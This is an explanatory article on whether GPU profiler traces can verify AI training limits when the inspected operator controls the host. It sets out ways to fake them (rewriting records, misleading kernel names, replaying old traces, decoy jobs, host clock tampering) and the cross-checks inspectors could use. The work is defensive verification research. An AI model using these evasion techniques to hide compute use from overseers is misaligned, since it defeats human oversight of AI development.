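# Forging and doctoring GPU profiler traces when the inspected party controls the host

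## What a profiler trace is and how it is produced

A profiler trace is a timed list of the work that a graphics processing unit (GPU) did while a program ran. Engineers collect traces to find out why a program is slow, but a trace could also serve as evidence in an inspection. Suppose two states agree to limit the training of new AI models but remain free to run the models they already have. Training and running a model use the same chips in the same buildings, so an inspector who visits a data center has to determine whether the GPUs were used to train a model or to run one. A trace that the inspector could trust would help considerably, but the operator under inspection controls the machine that produces it.

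No agreement yet requires operators to hand over traces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways states might check such an agreement and judges that the vast majority need years of research first. One approach it describes is compute accounting: a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the other side check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The inspector could check entries by re-running some of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trust, or by classifying jobs from measurements of the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power consumption and similar readings to be difficult against a well-resourced state, and more feasible if the inspector has temporary access to the operator's code. The case for using traces is that they are far more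 detailed than power readings and contain neither the model's weights nor its users' text. They do expose the names and sizes of the operator's computations, which a company may regard as trade secrets.

### The work a GPU does

A GPU is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. It sits in a server whose own processor, operating system, driver and user software make up the host. The host decides what the GPU does next and sends it commands through the driver, the software that lets programs communicate with the chip. A program that runs on the GPU is called a kernel, such as one that multiplies two matrices or adds up a column of numbers. (The core of an operating system is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated.) On chips from NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, programs launch kernels through a software platform called CUDA.

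Training a language model repeats one step many thousands of times, and each step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the backward pass, the GPU works backward through the model's layers to calculate how each weight should change to improve the predictions. This takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. When many GPUs train one model, they also exchange the results of the backward pass before updating the weights.

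Serving uses only the forward pass, with no backward pass or optimizer update, and has two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes the user's whole prompt at once, with large matrix multiplications that look much like the forward pass of training. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU must read the model's weights from memory again and does relatively little arithmetic with them, so a trace of decoding tends to show long, repetitive runs of short kernels. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model generates a great deal of text between updates, so a short trace of it could look like serving even if every record in the trace were true.

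### What CUPTI offers

Profilers for NVIDIA GPUs get their data through the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI), a library included with CUDA. NVIDIA's *CUPTI* documentation defines tracing as collecting timestamps and other details of CUDA activities such as kernel launches and memory copies. It defines profiling as collecting performance metrics for a kernel or a set of kernels in isolation. These metrics show how hard different parts of the chip worked, for example how many instructions they executed, and collecting them may require the tool to run the kernels, or the whole application, several times. A profiler trace is a product of tracing in NVIDIA's terms, so it shows what ran and when.

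CUPTI divides these jobs among several interfaces. The Activity API records each kernel, memory copy and CUDA call. It can also record telemetry, meaning coarse readings such as power, clock speed and temperature. The Callback API notifies a tool each time the program enters or leaves a CUDA function. Other interfaces gather metrics, including one that samples the GPU's performance monitors at fixed intervals.

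Other chips have similar profiling tools. The kernel record in MindStudio, Huawei's toolkit for its Ascend AI processors, likewise has a name, start and end times, a device, a stream and a correlation ID.

### The kernel activity record

The entry for a single kernel is the most useful kind of activity record for an inspector. NVIDIA's *CUPTI Activity API* reference lists more than forty fields for it. Many matter only to engineers who are tuning code. The ones that bear on an inspection are these:

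- **Name.** The kernel's name, as text.
- **Start and end.** The times at which the kernel began and finished running, in nanoseconds.
- **Queued and submitted.** The times at which the host put the launch in its command buffer and then sent that buffer to the GPU. CUPTI leaves these out unless the profiler asks for them before CUDA starts.
- **Device, context and stream.** The GPU, the program's workspace on that GPU, and the queue within the workspace. Kernels in the same stream run in order.
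- **Grid and block.** A kernel runs as many parallel threads. Threads form blocks and blocks form a grid, so these dimensions give the size of the launch.
- **Registers and memory.** How much of the chip's fast storage each thread or block needed.
- **Correlation ID.** A number that also appears in the record of the CUDA call that launched the kernel, so that a reader can match the request with its execution.
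- **Graph ID.** The CUDA graph, if any, that the kernel belonged to. A graph is a prepared sequence of operations that the host launches as a unit.

The six records below are invented. They show one training step of a toy model with a single trainable matrix, run on one GPU in one stream. Times are in microseconds from the start of the first kernel.

| Name | Start | End | Grid | Block | Correlation ID |
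|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gemm_bf16` | 0.0 | 412.6 | 64×32×1 | 256×1×1 | 90411 |
| `attention_fwd` | 414.1 | 655.9 | 16×32×4 | 128×1×1 | 90412 |
| `softmax_loss` | 657.3 | 701.8 | 8192×1×1 | 256×1×1 | 90415 |
| `attention_bwd` | 703.5 | 1,310.2 | 16×32×4 | 128×1×1 | 90420 |
| `gemm_bf16` | 1,311.9 | 1,723.8 | 32×32×1 | 256×1×1 | 90421 |
| `adam_update` | 1,725.6 | 1,866.8 | 4096×1×1 | 512×1×1 | 90433 |

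The forward pass ends with `softmax_loss`, which measures the error of the predictions. The next two rows are the backward pass, and the last row is the update by Adam, a widely used optimizer. The matrix multiplication `gemm_bf16` appears twice because both passes use the same general-purpose kernel. Its grid differs the second time because the backward pass produces a matrix of a different shape. The correlation IDs skip some numbers because the host made other CUDA calls in between. A step of a real model would fill many thousands of rows.

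Programmers choose the kernel names in a trace. The names `attention_bwd` and `adam_update` suggest that this job is training, since serving uses neither. Beside the name field, MindStudio's documentation has the comment "You are advised not to change the name," which implies that users can change it. NVIDIA's kernel record has no field for the input values, the number of arithmetic operations or the job's purpose. It also has no signature or checksum, so nothing in the record itself would show that someone had edited it.

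The format also changes often. The record described here is version 12, and NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityKernel12* page already marks it as deprecated. In CUDA 13.2, NVIDIA introduced user-defined records, at first as a beta feature, which let a profiler save memory by recording only the fields it selects. A missing field is therefore not necessarily suspicious. An inspector who relies on particular fields needs to specify them in advance, along with the CUPTI version.

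### From the chip to a file

The `attention_bwd` record in the table, for example, starts on the host, before the kernel has run. The training program calls a CUDA launch function, and CUPTI, if it is active, gives the call the correlation ID 90420. The driver turns the call into a command for the GPU. According to the online notes *gpu scheduling and drivers*, one part of the driver runs inside the user's program and reaches the GPU through another part that runs inside the operating system.

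The GPU runs the kernel and reads its own clock at the beginning and end, which gives the trace its start and end times. NVIDIA has two methods of collecting these times. In the traditional software method, the host adds instructions around the kernel's work that make the GPU record the time. The newer Hardware Event System (HES) collects the times through hardware events. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, HES arrived with CUDA 12.8 and the Blackwell generation of GPUs, and is more accurate, with minimal overhead. The operator cannot easily alter the circuits that keep the time, but the operator's software selects the collection method, and GPUs older than Blackwell support only the software method.

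Small processors inside the GPU run firmware, which starts the chip and manages it. NVIDIA writes and signs this firmware, and recent GPUs load only signed versions. An operator can choose among NVIDIA's releases but cannot ordinarily write a new one. At every later stage that the trace data passes through, the operator can substitute their own version.

The timing data passes to the driver, which runs on the host. NVIDIA writes the driver, but anyone with administrator rights there can replace it. NVIDIA also publishes the source code of the part that runs in the Linux kernel. To rely on the driver, an inspector needs independent evidence of which driver was running.

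**The CUPTI library.** CUPTI assembles the record. It joins the name, the launch details and the correlation ID with the times, which it first has to convert, because the GPU and the host keep separate clocks. NVIDIA states that CUPTI does this by linear interpolation after the fact. In the simplest case CUPTI knows two moments on both clocks, *g*₁ and *g*₂ on the GPU and *c*₁ and *c*₂ on the host. A GPU time *g* between them then becomes

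*c* = *c*₁ + (*g* − *g*₁) × (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*g*₂ − *g*₁).

The times in the trace are calculated from both the GPU's clock and the host's. For example, if the GPU's clock advances 1,000,000 nanoseconds while the host's advances 1,000,020, a kernel that started 400,000 nanoseconds into that interval by the GPU's clock is recorded as starting 400,008 nanoseconds into it. On Linux, the host clock that CUPTI uses by default is the system's ordinary clock, which an administrator can set.

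A profiler can also supply its own clock by registering a function that CUPTI calls whenever it needs the time, including when it converts GPU times. This has legitimate uses, such as aligning a trace with another tool's log, but it means that host software chooses the scale on which even GPU times are recorded. A wrong scale would stretch or shrink all durations between two clock readings in the same proportion. The ratio between the durations of two kernels in that interval would not change, so ratios are somewhat safer evidence than absolute times.

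According to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide for CUDA 12.9, the profiler gives CUPTI empty buffers, and CUPTI fills them with records, which can be in any order, and returns them. Once CUPTI returns a buffer, its contents are ordinary data in the profiler's memory. The profiler (NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, for example) then sorts the records and converts them to its own format. The operator can choose, modify or write the profiler.

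Finally, the profiler saves the trace to a file on disk. Anyone with write access to that file can edit or replace it.

The operator can therefore change the software at every stage from the driver onwards. Hardware timestamps improve the original clock readings but do not protect them as they pass through that software.

Hardware timestamps also have drawbacks for an inspector. When NVIDIA introduced HES, it was experimental and did not work with confidential computing, the mode in which a GPU encrypts its traffic and can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. It also did not work on GPUs divided into partitions or virtual GPUs. NVIDIA expected to remove these limits, but its later API reference, which covers features of CUDA 13.3, still lists error codes that a request to turn on HES can return for confidential computing, partitioned GPUs and virtualized GPUs. The queued and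 submitted times are also unavailable with HES, so an inspector who insists on hardware timestamps loses two fields that would help check whether launches and executions match.

Traces that nobody has tampered with also contain errors. In CUDA 13.5, NVIDIA fixed bugs that reported start and end times of zero to a second profiler when HES was active, omitted channel IDs for operations in CUDA graphs, and, in software tracing, reported some memory operations as kernels. CUPTI also records a time as zero when the GPU lacked the memory to store it. An inspector has to rule out the known bugs in the version that produced the trace before treating an oddity as a sign of tampering.

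### What a trace covers

CUPTI works inside a single process (one running program) and traces that process, so its trace does not automatically cover everything on the GPU. In *Missing CUDA runtime events from nsys report*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the missing events belonged to a background process that Nsight Systems had not launched. According to the reply, Nsight Systems has to launch a process itself to trace its CUDA calls and kernels, because it inserts its tracing code at launch. In another thread, *How to profile all CUDA activity on a system*, a user could see other processes on the timeline but got no CUDA trace for them. The advice was to launch all of them under a single profiling run. That works for an operator who wants a complete trace, but an inspector would still need to know that the run included every process.

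A third case is closer to what an inspector would worry about, although nobody involved was hiding anything. The user in *CUDA HW trace ends while SM activity continues long after (MPS setup)* was running dummy kernels and a language model on a GPU under the Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes share one chip. The trace ended, but the GPU's computing units stayed busy long afterwards. The profiler had attached only to the process with the dummy kernels, so its record ended when that process stopped launching them. The user noticed the gap only because the report also included a measure of activity for the whole GPU.

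Some CUPTI metrics cover the whole device, including those for traffic over the links between GPUs. Since CUDA 13.1, CUPTI can also record context switches, when the GPU switches from one program's workspace to another's. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityComputeEngineCtxSwitch* page describes a record with a context ID, a timestamp and a marker for the start or end of the switch. These records might show that a GPU had switched from the traced program to other work. An inspector would need to test whether they include other processes' workspaces, particularly because CUPTI's context IDs are unique only within a process.

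Even within one process, a trace can have gaps. CUPTI collects each kind of activity only after the profiler turns that kind on, and the profiler can turn on kernel records for some contexts and not others. The profiler can also detach from a running program and reattach any number of times. An empty stretch in a trace may therefore mean that the GPU was idle or that nothing was recording. CUPTI may also drop records if the profiler fails to provide an empty buffer. It counts the dropped records, and the count resets to zero when the profiler reads it. An inspector should ask for this count with every trace, although it too comes from software on the operator's host.

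## When a trace counts as authentic, accurate and complete

An operator can hand over a trace that contains no false records and still mislead the inspector, for example by leaving out half the chips. To keep such cases apart, it helps to define three properties that a trace can have:

- **Authentic.** The named tool produced the trace, and nobody has altered it since.
- **Accurate.** Every record matches what the GPU did, including which kernel ran, how large the launch was, and when it started and finished.
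- **Complete.** The trace covers all the work on all the chips during the period under inspection.

The difference between accuracy and completeness matters for inspections in general. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared work could happen in a known data center or in a hidden one. Traces can help only with known data centers, since a perfect record of every GPU at one site contains no information about another.

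Suppose an inspection covers a room with two GPUs between 9:00 and 10:00. The operator runs Nsight Systems on GPU 0, which is serving a model, and hands over the file untouched. The trace is authentic, and every record in it is true. But it is incomplete because it leaves out GPU 1, which spent the hour training.

A trace can also be authentic and complete but inaccurate, even if nobody cheats. The operator might trace both GPUs for the whole hour with a buggy version of CUPTI. In CUDA 13.5, NVIDIA fixed a bug that gave wrong byte counts for some batches of memory copies. A trace affected by that bug could list every copy but misstate how much data some of them moved.

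In the remaining case, the operator traces both GPUs properly, and then an engineer merges the two files with a homemade script. The merged file is accurate and complete, but Nsight Systems did not write it. The inspector cannot tell whether the script also deleted a few rows. Authenticity is useful mainly because the inspector does not have to check every record separately if the tool is reliable and nobody has touched its output.

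### Which property each forgery breaks

| Forgery | What the operator does | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating records | Writes false records, or puts software between the GPU and the profiler to change them | Authenticity, and usually accuracy |
| Renaming kernels | Gives training kernels names that suggest serving | Accuracy |
| Replay | Presents a recording of earlier serving as current work | Accuracy |
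| Decoy job | Profiles a real serving job while training goes unrecorded | Completeness |

Some of these assignments depend on how the inspector defines the terms. If the operator changes the data before it reaches the profiler, a genuine copy of Nsight Systems will write a false trace without anyone editing the file. The inspector should therefore define the "named tool" as everything from the driver to the finished file, so that interception anywhere along that path makes the trace inauthentic.

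A programmer can give a kernel a misleading name without tampering with any of the profiling tools. CUPTI copies the name correctly, and the recorded times and dimensions are still true. An inspector should therefore treat kernel names as part of the operator's declaration, not as measurements.

A replayed trace was authentic, accurate and complete when it was recorded, and is false only about the date. If the operator also edits the timestamps, the trace is no longer authentic. A trace of a decoy job contains nothing false, so comparing its records with one another would not expose the deception, and the inspector needs evidence about the rest of the site.

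### What a signature adds

The signer computes a digital signature from the file and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single digit of the file changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the file was accurate when they signed it. If the operator deletes the `adam_update` row from a training trace before signing the file, the signature will still be valid.

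Research on secure audit logs has dealt with this limit for decades. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that an attacker might take over. The machine begins with a secret key *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. Leaving out the encryption, it calculates two values for each entry *D*ₙ:

*Y*ₙ = *H*(*Y*ₙ₋₁, *D*ₙ) and *Z*ₙ = MAC(*A*ₙ, *Y*ₙ).

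Here *H* is a one-way hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse. A MAC (message authentication code) is a tag that only someone with the key can compute. The machine stores both values with the entry, calculates the next key as *A*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ₙ), and destroys the old key. Each *Y* depends on all the entries before it, so changing an old entry would change every later value.

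An attacker who takes over the machine just after entry 500 finds the key *A*₅₀₁ but cannot recover the earlier keys. The attacker can delete old entries but cannot rewrite them, and the trusted computer will detect the deletion at the next contact. This protection of earlier entries is called *forward integrity*, a term that *Accountability of Things* (2023) credits to Bellare and Yee. It does not cover later entries because, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, once attackers control the machine, it will log "whatever the attacker wants it to write."

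Storing the keys more safely does not remove this limit. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) considers an attacker who controls the whole system but cannot extract the keys from a hardware security module, a separate device that guards them. Even then, the scheme can authenticate only the entries made between startup and the moment the attacker's code gains full privileges.

In an inspection, the operator has full privileges before the machine writes entry 0, so there is no protected period. Under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the operator could copy *A*₀ and later use it to write a new log with valid codes, unless the inspector had already collected the original. Commercial logs can have a similar weakness. CloudTrail, a logging service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), provides digests for checking a log's integrity, but the check assumes that users can trust AWS as the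 operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that this assumption fails when the operator is a party to a dispute.

Signed logs are still useful if the operator must send each entry, or at least its hash, to the inspector while the GPUs are working, because the operator then cannot revise the trace afterwards. To cheat, they would have to commit to a false version before knowing which chips or hours the inspector will check by other means. Schneier and Kelsey consider their scheme worthwhile only where there is no reliable, constant connection to a trusted computer. But a log sent over such a connection can still be incomplete. *Accountability of Things* explains that remote logging cannot detect entries suppressed before the machine sends them.

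### Why a trace alone cannot bind the operator

The problem with signatures is one instance of a broader argument against relying on traces. The argument has three premises:

1. Software on the host assembles every record in the trace.
2. The operator controls that software.
3. Nothing in a record depends on a secret that the GPU holds and the operator does not.

An operator who controls the host could present the same trace whether the GPUs were training or serving. They could run a real serving job and copy its records instead of inventing plausible ones. Evidence verifies an operator's claim only if they could not have produced it had the claim been false. A trace from the operator's host does not meet that standard by itself.

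Researchers have reached the same conclusion about telemetry, which is less detailed than a trace but reaches the inspector by much the same route. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings from NVIDIA's management library, NVML, such as power and memory use. It identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but they stress that the result holds only if the readings are trustworthy, because an operator with sufficient privileges could return forged values. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, add that no improvement to the classifier could detect this forgery. According to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, such methods need tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip, and these do not yet exist.

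The argument implies that a trace with no visible faults is weak evidence until the inspector has something independent to compare it with. Forging such a trace may still take considerable work, because the false records have to agree with one another and with whatever else the inspector can observe.

### Closed drivers, signed firmware and hardware timestamps

Premise 2 requires only that the operator can replace or bypass the software, which is possible without the source code. NVIDIA keeps the source code of CUPTI and of much of its driver secret, which makes them hard to modify and some forgeries harder. But it delivers CUPTI as a dynamic library, a separate file that a profiler loads when it runs, and publishes the format of the records. An operator could also leave the driver and CUPTI alone and change the records after CUPTI returns them.

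Signed firmware is a more serious obstacle. The operator ordinarily cannot write new firmware, so the GPU's internal processors should behave as NVIDIA intended. But this protects the data only until it leaves the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data center GPU, has no built-in way to seal logs. It adds that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters even though the vendor signs the firmware. Premise 3 would be false if the firmware signed each record with a key the operator could not reach, and attested profiling would need something of this kind.

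Hardware timestamps show when a kernel ran but not what it was for, and host software still converts them to the host's time. NVIDIA's notes for CUDA 12.6 list an improvement to the accuracy of this conversion, so the same GPU readings could give slightly different times in different versions of CUPTI. According to NVIDIA, if the profiler requests hardware timestamps before the driver starts, CUPTI may later switch to the software method and send the profiler an error. An inspector would learn of the switch only if the operator's profiler reported the error.

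Even a trusted copy of the profiler, brought by the inspector, would run on the operator's operating system and get its data through the operator's driver, and either could supply false records. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a protected path from the chip to the inspector as well as proof that the monitoring software is genuine.

### Cloud tenants and hardware operators

How far premise 2 holds depends on who is being inspected. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who rents GPU time and controls only user software, from a hardware operator, who controls all the software on the machine. The tenant has to deceive the cloud provider, while the hardware operator has to deceive an outside regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's defense against a hardware operator assumes that the chips have special mechanisms to stop anyone from disabling or tampering with the readings, or injecting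 false ones.

Access rules for profiling data reflect this difference in power. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* page, a Linux administrator can always use the GPU's performance counters and decides which other users may do so. A user inside a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, needs permission from the host. Since driver R610, the administrator can also let users measure their own programs without letting them measure the whole GPU.

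A cloud provider can therefore take measurements that its tenants cannot. A tenant's trace is still not trustworthy on its own, because the tenant controls the user software, including CUPTI and the profiler. But the provider can compare the trace with readings for the whole GPU that the tenant cannot change. An inspector could use those readings if the provider is independent of the tenant. There is no such independent provider when a company trains models in its own data centers, or when a state directs its cloud providers to cooperate in a violation.

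Monfared and colleagues define four trust settings according to whether an outsider can rely on the host, the GPU, or both. They use these settings to study timing probes, but the settings also help show when the host-control argument applies to traces. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that is meant to be secure even against the machine's administrator.

| Setting | What the inspector can trust | Consequence for a trace |
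|---|---|---|
| Untrusted host and GPU | Nothing, including the GPU's firmware | The argument applies in full |
| TEE on the host only | Software inside the TEE | The TEE could assemble records correctly, but from GPU data that may be false |
| Confidential computing | A secure channel between host and GPU that the vendor supports | Some readings have protection, but nothing guarantees a full account of the GPU's work |
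| Trusted host, untrusted GPU | The host and its software | Premise 2 is false, but a modified GPU could still supply false data |

None of the four settings exactly matches an operator who runs ordinary NVIDIA GPUs with genuine firmware on a host that the operator controls. The setting with an untrusted host and GPU is the closest. It is also the safest for an inspector to assume, because genuine firmware helps little if the host can change the data afterwards. Some researchers therefore give the inspector a separate instrument. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the operator controls the GPU's software and may run any workload, but cannot touch the inspector's probe on the GPU's power supply.

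### Measuring the cost of a forgery

An operator who could forge a trace may still decide that it is not worth the trouble. Four measures allow an inspector to compare forgeries:

- **Engineering effort.** The skilled work needed to build the forgery and keep it working, for example in person-months. Changes to CUPTI's record format add to this.
- **Extra chips.** The GPUs that the forgery itself occupies, as a share of those that do the hidden training.
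- **Lost training throughput.** The reduction in the speed of the hidden training.
- **People who must know.** Everyone who has to know that the trace is false for the forgery to work.

For throughput, Gargiulo and Kulp provide a convenient formula:

penalty = 100 × (1 − disguised training speed ÷ normal training speed),

with both speeds in training tokens per second. They tested four ways of disguising training from a probe on the power supply and found penalties of 28.1% to 69.3% relative to full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. At 69.3%, training runs at 30.7% of its normal speed and takes about 3.3 times as long. These are the costs of changing the work itself. An operator who only changes the records may not have to slow the training at all.

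Operators can make up for lost speed with more chips. If forging traces cut training speed by 50%, they would need twice as many, assuming that speed is proportional to the number of chips. To avoid counting the slowdown twice, an inspector should count chips as extra only if the forgery itself needs them, as a decoy job does. Extra chips could also expose the forgery, because compute accounting is supposed to cover every chip at the site.

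The number of people who know that a trace is false matters because any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programs depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A technician who installs a modified driver without knowing its purpose does not count as an accomplice. Neither do researchers who know about the training but believe the inspector received a true trace, although they could still report the training.

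## What a true trace must be consistent with

False records have to agree with facts in the trace itself, such as the size of a launch and how long it took. They also have to agree with the traces of neighboring GPUs, the small irregularities of real hardware, and logs that the operator keeps for other reasons. An inspector can start with a single record and widen the comparison from there. Each check has to allow for how much genuine traces vary, because a check that honest operators often fail is of little use.

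### One record

A kernel cannot finish before the chip has done the arithmetic and moved the data. If a kernel performs *F* operations and moves *B* bytes, on a chip with a peak speed of *R* operations per second and a memory bandwidth of *W* bytes per second, it must take at least

max(*F* ÷ *R*, *B* ÷ *W*).

In the toy training step, the first `gemm_bf16` record has a grid of 64 × 32 blocks and a duration of 412.6 microseconds. If each block computes a tile of 128 × 128 numbers, the output has 8,192 × 4,096 numbers, each of which is the sum of *K* products and takes 2*K* operations. The record does not contain *K*, but the chip's peak speed limits it. If the kernel ran on an H100, which has a peak of about 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, it could do at most 4.08 × 10¹¹ operations in that time, so *K* cannot exceed about 6,080. If the operator declares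 a *K* of 4,096, the kernel would have run at 666 teraFLOP/s, or 67% of peak, which is believable, but a *K* of 8,192 would require an impossible 1,332 teraFLOP/s.

The second `gemm_bf16` has half as many blocks but took almost the same time. That makes sense if *K* doubled to 8,192, as it would when the backward pass sums over 8,192 tokens. The `softmax_loss` record has 8,192 blocks, which suggests the same number of tokens.

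Memory bandwidth limits how fast `adam_update` can run. For each weight, Adam reads a 2-byte gradient, a 4-byte copy of the weight and two 4-byte running averages. It writes the last three back, along with a 2-byte copy of the weight for the next forward pass, so it moves 28 bytes per weight. Updating the toy model's 16.8 million weights therefore takes at least 140.2 microseconds at the H100's 3.35 TB/s. The recorded time of 141.2 microseconds passes this check, but it implies 99% of the maximum bandwidth, so an inspector should ask to see the same kernel run that fast on a trusted chip.

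These limits rule out kernels that are too fast. Kernels that seem too slow are harder to judge, partly because GPUs run at different clock speeds. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports average clock speeds from about 945 to 1,980 MHz across 286,212 H100s working at full utilization. Since peak arithmetic speed rises with the clock, a matrix multiplication could take twice as long on one H100 as on another even if nobody altered the trace.

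PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, can record the sizes of each operation's inputs, which let an inspector calculate the work more exactly. Its execution traces list each operation with the shapes and types of its inputs and outputs. In *Mystique*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2023) re-ran the listed operations as benchmarks, and the execution times were close to those of the original production jobs. An inspector could do the same on a trusted machine and compare the durations with the operator's trace. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a similar approach from computer security, which compares a kernel's behavior with a reference from known good runs. The execution trace also comes from the operator's host, so it mainly adds records that a forger has to keep consistent.

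### Measuring the work with Wave

The GPU's performance counters can supply the operation and byte counts that a trace lacks. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check the size of a served model without examining its weights. It collects them with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that measures kernels individually, while the model generates two tokens, the first from prefill and the second from decode. The check uses the decode measurements.

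The method works because a model's dimensions determine how much data its kernels load. For example, a square layer of width *d* with 2-byte weights has to load 2*d*² bytes in a decode step, so if the counters show 33.6 MB, the width is about 4,096. Wave searches for a model that fits the measurements but breaks the declared limit on size, and a match counts against the declaration. The limit can be a minimum or a maximum. A minimum is useful to a cloud customer who suspects the provider of serving a smaller model. An operator might try to get around a maximum by splitting large matrix multiplications into several small ones.

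The code released with the paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests both limits with a margin of 25%. A model should pass when the declared minimum is 0.75 times its actual size and fail when the minimum is 1.25 times that size. The tests of the minimum use GPT-2, Llama and Qwen configurations on three kinds of GPU, including the H100. The tests of the maximum use 14 cases, 13 of them with split layers, at a hidden dimension of only 1,024. They do not show whether Wave could detect a model 10% over the limit, or how it would perform on much wider models.

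Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave uses 24 counters and distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. That figure doesn't measure the error rate of the size limits or how well Wave separates training from serving. They put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a job that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds. An inspector could hardly use Wave continuously, but measuring one decode step in 10,000 would slow the service by only 0.12–0.53% on average. But the measured steps would be useless for timing checks, and the counter readings would still reach the inspector through the operator's host.

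### One training step

Suppose a model with *P* = 8 billion parameters trains on *T* = 262,144 tokens per step, using eight H100s in one server. Each GPU sustains 400 teraFLOP/s, about 40% of its peak, so together they perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2*PT* operations. The backward pass needs 4*PT*, because it calculates how both the weights and the inputs of each layer affect the error. The GPUs then exchange gradients, and each GPU updates one eighth of the weights, an arrangement called sharding. Finally, they exchange the new weights. In each exchange, a GPU sends 14 GB over links that carry about 450 GB/s in each direction.

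| Part of the step | Work | Minimum or expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2*PT* = 4.19 × 10¹⁵ operations | 1.31 s |
| Backward pass | 4*PT* = 8.39 × 10¹⁵ operations | 2.62 s |
| Gradient exchange | 14 GB sent per GPU | 31 ms |
| Optimizer update | 28 GB moved within each GPU | 8 ms |
| Weight exchange | 14 GB sent per GPU | 31 ms |

If these parts run one after another, a step takes about 4.0 seconds. In practice, training programs overlap some communication with the backward pass. They may also split each GPU's 32,768 tokens into smaller groups called microbatches. With four microbatches, the trace would alternate between 0.33-second forward passes and 0.66-second backward passes.

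Serving the same model produces a very different trace. If one GPU holds all the weights in 2-byte form, each decode step has to read 16 GB, which takes about 5 ms. The GPU could complete about 840 decode steps in the time of one training step. Decode steps of 3 ms would be impossible for this model unless the operator had compressed the weights to one byte each, which would lower the minimum to 2.4 ms. The operator therefore has to declare the precision of the weights as well as their number.

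**Order.** The update cannot begin until the gradients are ready. True traces of the same work should also list the kernels in nearly the same order. *Herschel* (2026) compared Hprof, a profiler for production serving, with PyTorch's profiler in separate runs of the same workload, and the kernels ran in identical order. That test covered one model, and in live serving the order also depends on when requests arrive. But if an inspector re-runs a declared job with the same software and inputs, a different order needs an explanation.

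The backward pass should take about twice as long as the forward pass. The ratio can legitimately rise to about 3, because many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. The 2*PT* rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which adds about 13% to the forward pass for a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 and texts of 8,192 tokens.

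Dividing a model among GPUs can further distort the ratio of backward to forward time. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance. Many used pipeline parallelism, in which each group of GPUs handles a different set of layers, called a stage. In one four-stage test, the last stage also calculated the loss, and its forward pass took 2.07 times as long as an average stage's, while its backward pass took 1.41 times as long. If the average stage had a ratio of 2, the last had a ratio of about 1.4. An inspector should therefore calculate the expected ratio for each GPU from the declared model instead of using one number for all of them.

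The whole pattern should repeat about every four seconds, apart from pauses to save the model. The 8 ms update marks each repetition and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, is also the phase that makes training stand out most in power measurements.

### Several GPUs at once

GPUs working on the same job have to wait for each other. The gradient exchange is a collective operation, in which every GPU in a group takes part. In Lin and colleagues' model of these jobs, no GPU can begin transferring data until all of them have launched the operation. The GPUs' records of a collective must therefore overlap, and they should end at nearly the same time.

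Suppose seven GPUs in the example finish the backward pass after 3.93 seconds and the eighth, which is 3% slower, finishes after 4.05. The seven fast GPUs start the exchange early and wait, so their traces record it as lasting about 150 ms, while the slow GPU's trace records 31 ms. If the inspector subtracts the latest start from each end time, all eight show a transfer of about 31 ms. A forger who shortens the slow GPU's backward pass also has to change the waiting times on the other seven. If the forger deletes the exchange from one trace, the other seven traces still show an exchange with that GPU.

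Collectives alone do not indicate training, because GPUs that share the layers of a served model also have to combine their results repeatedly in every step. The exchange of a full set of gradients once per step is stronger evidence of training, if the inspector can find out how much data each collective moved.

Lin and colleagues turned such rules into a simulator. It starts each operation when its dependencies have finished, adds the duration from the trace, and calculates how long the whole job should take. An inspector could use the same method to test whether the traces from a large job are consistent with each other. The researchers discarded the few traces whose simulated time was off by 5% or more. Nobody had forged those traces, so an inspector who finds a mismatch of that size should ask about it before alleging forgery.

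A slow GPU should also delay the rest of the job. Golden and colleagues estimated that running one GPU in a pipeline at 1,200 MHz, while the others ran normally, would raise the 95th-percentile step time by 6.87–18.34%, depending on which stage contained the slow GPU. If a trace shows one GPU running that slowly but the others never waiting for it, somebody has probably altered the trace or combined records from different runs.

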